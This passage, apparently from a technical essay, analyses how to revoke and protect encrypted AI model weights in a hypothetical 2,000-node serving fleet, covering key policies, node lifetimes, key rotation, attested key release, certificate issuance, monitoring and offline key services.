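If a wrapping key has copies in several regions, the company has to change each copy separately. AWS's *Control access to multi-Region keys* explains that AWS does not synchronise the key policies of related keys. One copy can also stay enabled while another is disabled. Because all the copies contain the same key material, if the company edited three regions' policies and forgot the fourth, someone with the wrapped data key could still have it unwrapped in the fourth. The company can guard against this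 by changing all four regions with one script and then sending each region a test request that it should refuse. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for a similar test after updates to the key-release system, with one request that should succeed and one that should fail.

Trail of Bits warns that systems must expect these delays and temporary inconsistencies. For weights, a delay of minutes matters mainly if the intruder is active during the revocation, because a single request can get the key, and an intruder who had access for days beforehand has probably already made one.

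### How long old nodes last

Replacement gradually removes nodes that loaded the weights before a revocation. If each node has a 10% chance of replacement each day, the share of the original nodes left after t days is:

share left = 0.9ᵗ

After seven days, about 48% of the original nodes (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) would still have the weights in memory. About 85 nodes would remain after 30 days, and the expected number would not fall below one until day 73. If an intruder had broken into one of the nodes, or all of them were running a faulty version, ordinary replacement would be far too slow.

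Which nodes the company replaces makes a large difference. If it always replaced the oldest 200, all the original nodes would be gone in ten days, with no extra key releases. Hardware faults don't follow that order, but a company can choose the oldest nodes when it shrinks the fleet or updates its software.

A time limit on every node is more dependable. The calculation below assumes that random replacements continue at 10% a day.

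| Longest time a node may run | Time until all earlier nodes have gone | Key releases per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | More than two months | 8 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 16 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 31 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 83 |

At 83 restarts an hour, the key service would handle ten times its usual number of requests, which is still easily manageable. The loss of serving capacity is also small if nodes load quickly. With a two-minute load, about three nodes would be loading at any moment. With the CryptoTensors prototype's 22-minute load, it would be about 31 nodes, or 1.5% of the fleet. The company would need to spread the restarts over the day. It would also need to let nodes keep the encrypted file on their disks, because otherwise downloads would rise from 200 TB a day to 2,000 TB.

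The limit also has to be enforced from outside the node, because an intruder who controls a node can switch off its timer. The machine management system can power off each node and restart it from approved software, but a key cached on the node's disk would survive the restart.

Daily restarts limit how long an undiscovered intruder can stay on a node, but they do nothing about data the intruder has already sent out. Restarting each node at least weekly, and having a tested procedure for restarting the whole fleet within a day, would give much of the benefit with far fewer restarts.

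### Rotating the wrapping key

Rotating a wrapping key does very little to revoke access. The key service uses new key material for later wrapping, but AWS keeps all earlier versions so that old data stays readable, and automatically chooses the right version when someone asks to unwrap a data key. For this reason, AWS says rotation adds no security benefit and recommends it only to customers whose regulations or contracts require it. Rotation also does not change the data keys or re-encrypt the data under them.

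A company can instead create a separate wrapping key and switch to it by hand. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* tells customers to keep the original key enabled so that they can still decrypt older data. While it stays enabled, anyone with permission to use it can still unwrap the old data keys. Trail of Bits similarly notes that rotating a compromised wrapping key leaves the data keys it protected decryptable.

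Pattern Labs and Anthropic list insufficient key rotation among the risks to encrypted weights, which seems to conflict with AWS's advice. They are concerned that a compromised wrapping key may expose everything it has protected. Using a new wrapping key for each model release would limit the exposure, because the company could disable the old key when it retired the old model. Rotating a single key every year would not limit it, because AWS keeps the old versions of the key.

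The ReEncrypt operation in AWS's key service unwraps a data key and wraps it under another wrapping key without showing the data key to the caller. It could move the fleet's data key to a new wrapping key in one request. Trail of Bits notes that ReEncrypt does not support attestation, and advises designing systems so that they never need it. An attacker with permission to use ReEncrypt on the company's wrapping key could move the data key to their own wrapping key and unwrap it there. A key policy that requires an approved measurement for ordinary unwrapping should therefore also deny ReEncrypt.

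### Replacing the data key

Two of the operations that do support attestation are unwrapping a data key and generating a new one. An attested program can therefore replace both keys without exposing either data key, provided that it also re-encrypts the weights:

1. The company creates a new wrapping key with a correct policy.
2. The program has the key service unwrap the old data key and generate a new one under the new wrapping key.
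3. The program decrypts each chunk of the file with the old data key and encrypts it with the new one.
4. The company distributes the new file, its wrapped key and a new signed list of chunk hashes.
5. Once new nodes are starting correctly, the company disables the old wrapping key.
6. The company deletes every copy of the old encrypted file that it can find.

Decrypting and re-encrypting 1 TB of weights would take about two and a half minutes at the AES speed that Asad and Grunseid measured on one processor core. Sending the new file to another region at 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds. Running nodes would not have to reload anything, since the weights have not changed.

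The sixth step is the difficult one because copies of the old file may be on the disks of all 2,000 nodes, in four regions' storage and in backups. After 30 days, the company would also have to know what happened to the disks of the 6,000 nodes it had retired. A new data key protects the model only if the thief has no copy of the old file and cannot get one.

To see why, let W be the weights, and let K₁ and K₂ be the old and new data keys. The old and new files are:

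C₁ = Enc(K₁, W)

C₂ = Enc(K₂, W)

Both files contain the same W. A thief with K₁ cannot decrypt C₂, but if they have C₁, they don't need to.

| What the thief has | What the thief can do after the company replaces the key |
|---|---|
| Old data key only | Nothing, unless they find a surviving copy of the old file |
| Old data key and old encrypted file | Read the whole model |
| Old encrypted file and wrapped data key | Nothing, unless they get the data key or a way to unwrap it |
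| Decrypted weights | Use the model as before |

The key service cannot recall decrypted weights. A stolen decrypted copy works without any key, so the company can only try to find it, take legal action, or make it less valuable by releasing a better model. If that model has newly trained weights and its own data key, the old data key does not expose it.

A thief who has only the encrypted file and the wrapped key may keep them in the hope of a later break-in, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". Deleting the old wrapping key prevents anyone, even someone with an administrator's account, from using the key service to unwrap the stolen key. The thief would then need a data key that someone had already released, or a way to break the encryption.

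AWS deletes a wrapping key only after a waiting period. Pulumi, a tool for managing cloud resources, lists the allowed range as 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key cannot unwrap anything during that time, but the company can cancel the deletion. The wait protects against mistakes and sabotage, since deleting the fleet's current wrapping key would prevent any new node from starting. Trail of Bits recommends a waiting period long enough for staff to react, alarms for deletion events, and account-wide rules against deletion. In the invented fleet, failed starts would also warn staff, usually within minutes.

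### How a new node gets an identity

Constant replacement means that the company has to give 200 machines a day permission to request the data key, and take that permission away when each machine leaves. It can keep an *inventory* of which machines it owns and what each should be doing, and use a short-lived certificate to link a node's attestation to its inventory entry for long enough to obtain the key:

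1. The system that manages the fleet records a planned start, with the machine's hardware identifier, its region and the software version it should run.
2. The node starts, creates a key pair inside its TEE and produces an attestation that contains the public key.
3. A certificate service compares the attestation with the approved measurements and with the planned start.
4. If everything matches, the service issues a certificate for the node's public key, valid for perhaps an hour.
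5. The node presents the certificate and its attestation to the key broker, which releases the data key and marks the planned start as used.

The certificate expires so soon that nobody has to revoke it. At 200 starts a day, about eight one-hour certificates would be valid at any moment. With 90-day certificates, 18,000 would be valid, and about 16,000 of them would belong to machines that had already left the fleet. The company would have to revoke each of those and keep the key broker's list of revoked certificates up to date.

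Machines that have to renew short-lived certificates every hour usually fail if the certificate service does. A serving node can avoid this by using its certificate only to get the data key, because it then needs a new certificate only when it loads the weights again.

This design makes the inventory a target, because an intruder who could add a planned start to it and had a machine running the approved software would receive a valid certificate. Changes to the inventory therefore need protection similar to that for the key policy. People can't approve 200 entries a day one by one, but they can approve limits, such as which hardware identifiers are eligible and how many nodes a region may start in an hour.

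### One illicit request among 200

An extra request barely changes the daily total. If each of the 2,000 nodes has a 10% chance of being replaced on a given day, the number of starts will differ from 200 by 13 or more on roughly a third of days. An alarm based on the total would miss a single illicit request, and would probably miss ten. Under a 24-hour limit, the illicit request would be one among 2,000.

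Matching each request to a planned start works much better. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* explains that the log entry for an attested request includes information from the attestation. For Nitro Enclaves, this includes the measurement of the software and an enclave identifier that contains the machine's identifier. The company running the fleet can compare both with its inventory and investigate any key release that has no planned start, went to the wrong software version or is the second for the same start.

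Some legitimate requests will also fail to match. For example, a node might receive the key, crash while loading and request the key again. If 5% of starts did this, staff would see ten unexplained releases a day. They could investigate ten, but not 200. The company could reduce the number by having the management system record every retry as a new planned start.

AWS includes the attestation fields only when the request contains an attestation. In a fleet that requires attestation, a successful release without those fields is a serious warning that the key policy may have a gap, such as a rule that lets an administrator's role unwrap the data key.

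NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for logging every attestation and key release without recording any keys, weights or customer data. A log entry appears only after the key is released, so the log can reveal an unplanned release but not prevent it.

### Withdrawing a vulnerable version

When someone finds a security hole in the serving software or a processor's firmware, the company should remove that version's measurement from the approved list so that an attacker cannot use the old version to get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend taking extra care when retiring a version because of a security flaw.

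This conflicts somewhat with ordinary engineering practice. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the earlier measurements when they update the software, so they can roll back if the new version fails. A company can keep those measurements in its records but remove them from the active list once it knows the earlier version is unsafe. Restoring them would then require new approval.

Removing the measurement does not affect nodes that already have the weights. Suppose 60% of the fleet's machines, including the spares, have faulty firmware, a fix exists, and updating and reloading a node takes 30 minutes.

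| What the company does after withdrawing the measurement | Capacity lost | Vulnerable nodes still serving after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for normal replacement | Up to 120 nodes on the first day, until the spares have the fix | 1,080 |
| Updates 100 nodes at a time | 100 nodes for six hours | None |
| Stops all vulnerable nodes at once | 1,200 nodes, until they have the fix | None |

Updating in batches is usually the best choice, since it reduces capacity by only 5% for six hours. The company should update its spare machines first, because any spare that still has the flaw will fail to get the key when it tries to join the fleet. Stopping every vulnerable node makes sense if attackers are already using the flaw and can reach the nodes. If the manufacturer has no fix yet, the company has to choose between running vulnerable nodes and losing 60% of its capacity for an unknown time.

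If the flaw has already exposed a processor's signing key, the company also has to remove that processor from its list of known machines, because the attacker can forge the processor's attestations.

Manufacturers can also withdraw trust. Verifiers rely on *collateral*, which is signed information from the manufacturer about valid certificates and current firmware. The verifier in NVIDIA's design rejects an attestation if this information has been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, verification also fails if the collateral or revocation data is missing or out of date. A verifier that could not download fresh data would therefore eventually refuse every new node, including sound ones. Refusing is safer for the weights, but the company needs a warning well before the data expires.

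NVIDIA includes a way to stop all key release in an emergency. Operators must record who stopped it, why, what it affected and how they will approve the restart. The hypothetical fleet would lose about eight nodes an hour during a stop, so the company could tolerate a stop of a few hours while it investigated.

### Keeping the key service offline

If the invented fleet adopted Pattern Labs and Anthropic's offline key service and started replacement nodes in batches, the protection would depend on how often the company connected the service. The table below assumes that each connection lasts ten minutes and that connections are evenly spaced through the day. The last column also assumes that a thief's stolen credentials work for one hour, starting at a random time.

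| Connections per day | Share of the day connected | Average number of nodes waiting | Chance that the thief can reach the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 50 | 10% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 17 | 29% |
| 24 | 17% | 4 | 100% |

Connecting every hour uses almost no capacity, but it doesn't protect against this thief, because every one-hour period overlaps a connection. Connecting twice a day would stop the thief nine times out of ten. Neither schedule stops an intruder who can wait 12 hours.

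The schedule also has to fit the fleet's other security measures. With a 24-hour limit on nodes and two connections a day, about 1,000 nodes would have to reload at each connection, taking half the fleet out of service. With hourly connections, 83 nodes, or about 4% of the fleet, would reload each time.

Keeping the key service offline between connections helps with revocation. If the company discovers stolen credentials during that time, it can change the policy before anyone can use them, and the change has time to spread. The service also can't be attacked over the network for most of the day. But a broker that stays online and accepts only planned starts could stop many of the same illicit requests, so disconnection adds the most protection when the company fears an attack on the key service itself.

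The system that decides when to connect the service needs as much protection as the key policy. If a start request connects the service automatically, an intruder who can send a convincing request can bring it online. Staff also need an emergency procedure for connecting the service early, because a region that loses power cannot wait 12 hours. An attacker could cause an outage to make them use it.

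AWS customers cannot take AWS's key service offline, but they can get a similar effect by keeping their key material in an external key store on their own equipment and disconnecting the store. AWS says this makes the wrapping keys unusable. Disabling the wrapping key between connections is easier, but anyone with permission to enable the key can undo it.

The proposal works best for a small fleet. A restricted model on 20 nodes, with the same 10% replacement rate, would need two starts a day. Two people could approve each start and connect the key release service for ten minutes. The service would then be offline for more than 98% of the day, and replacement nodes wouldn't have to wait for a scheduled connection. For a public model on 2,000 nodes, checking every request against a planned start is probably a better use of effort.
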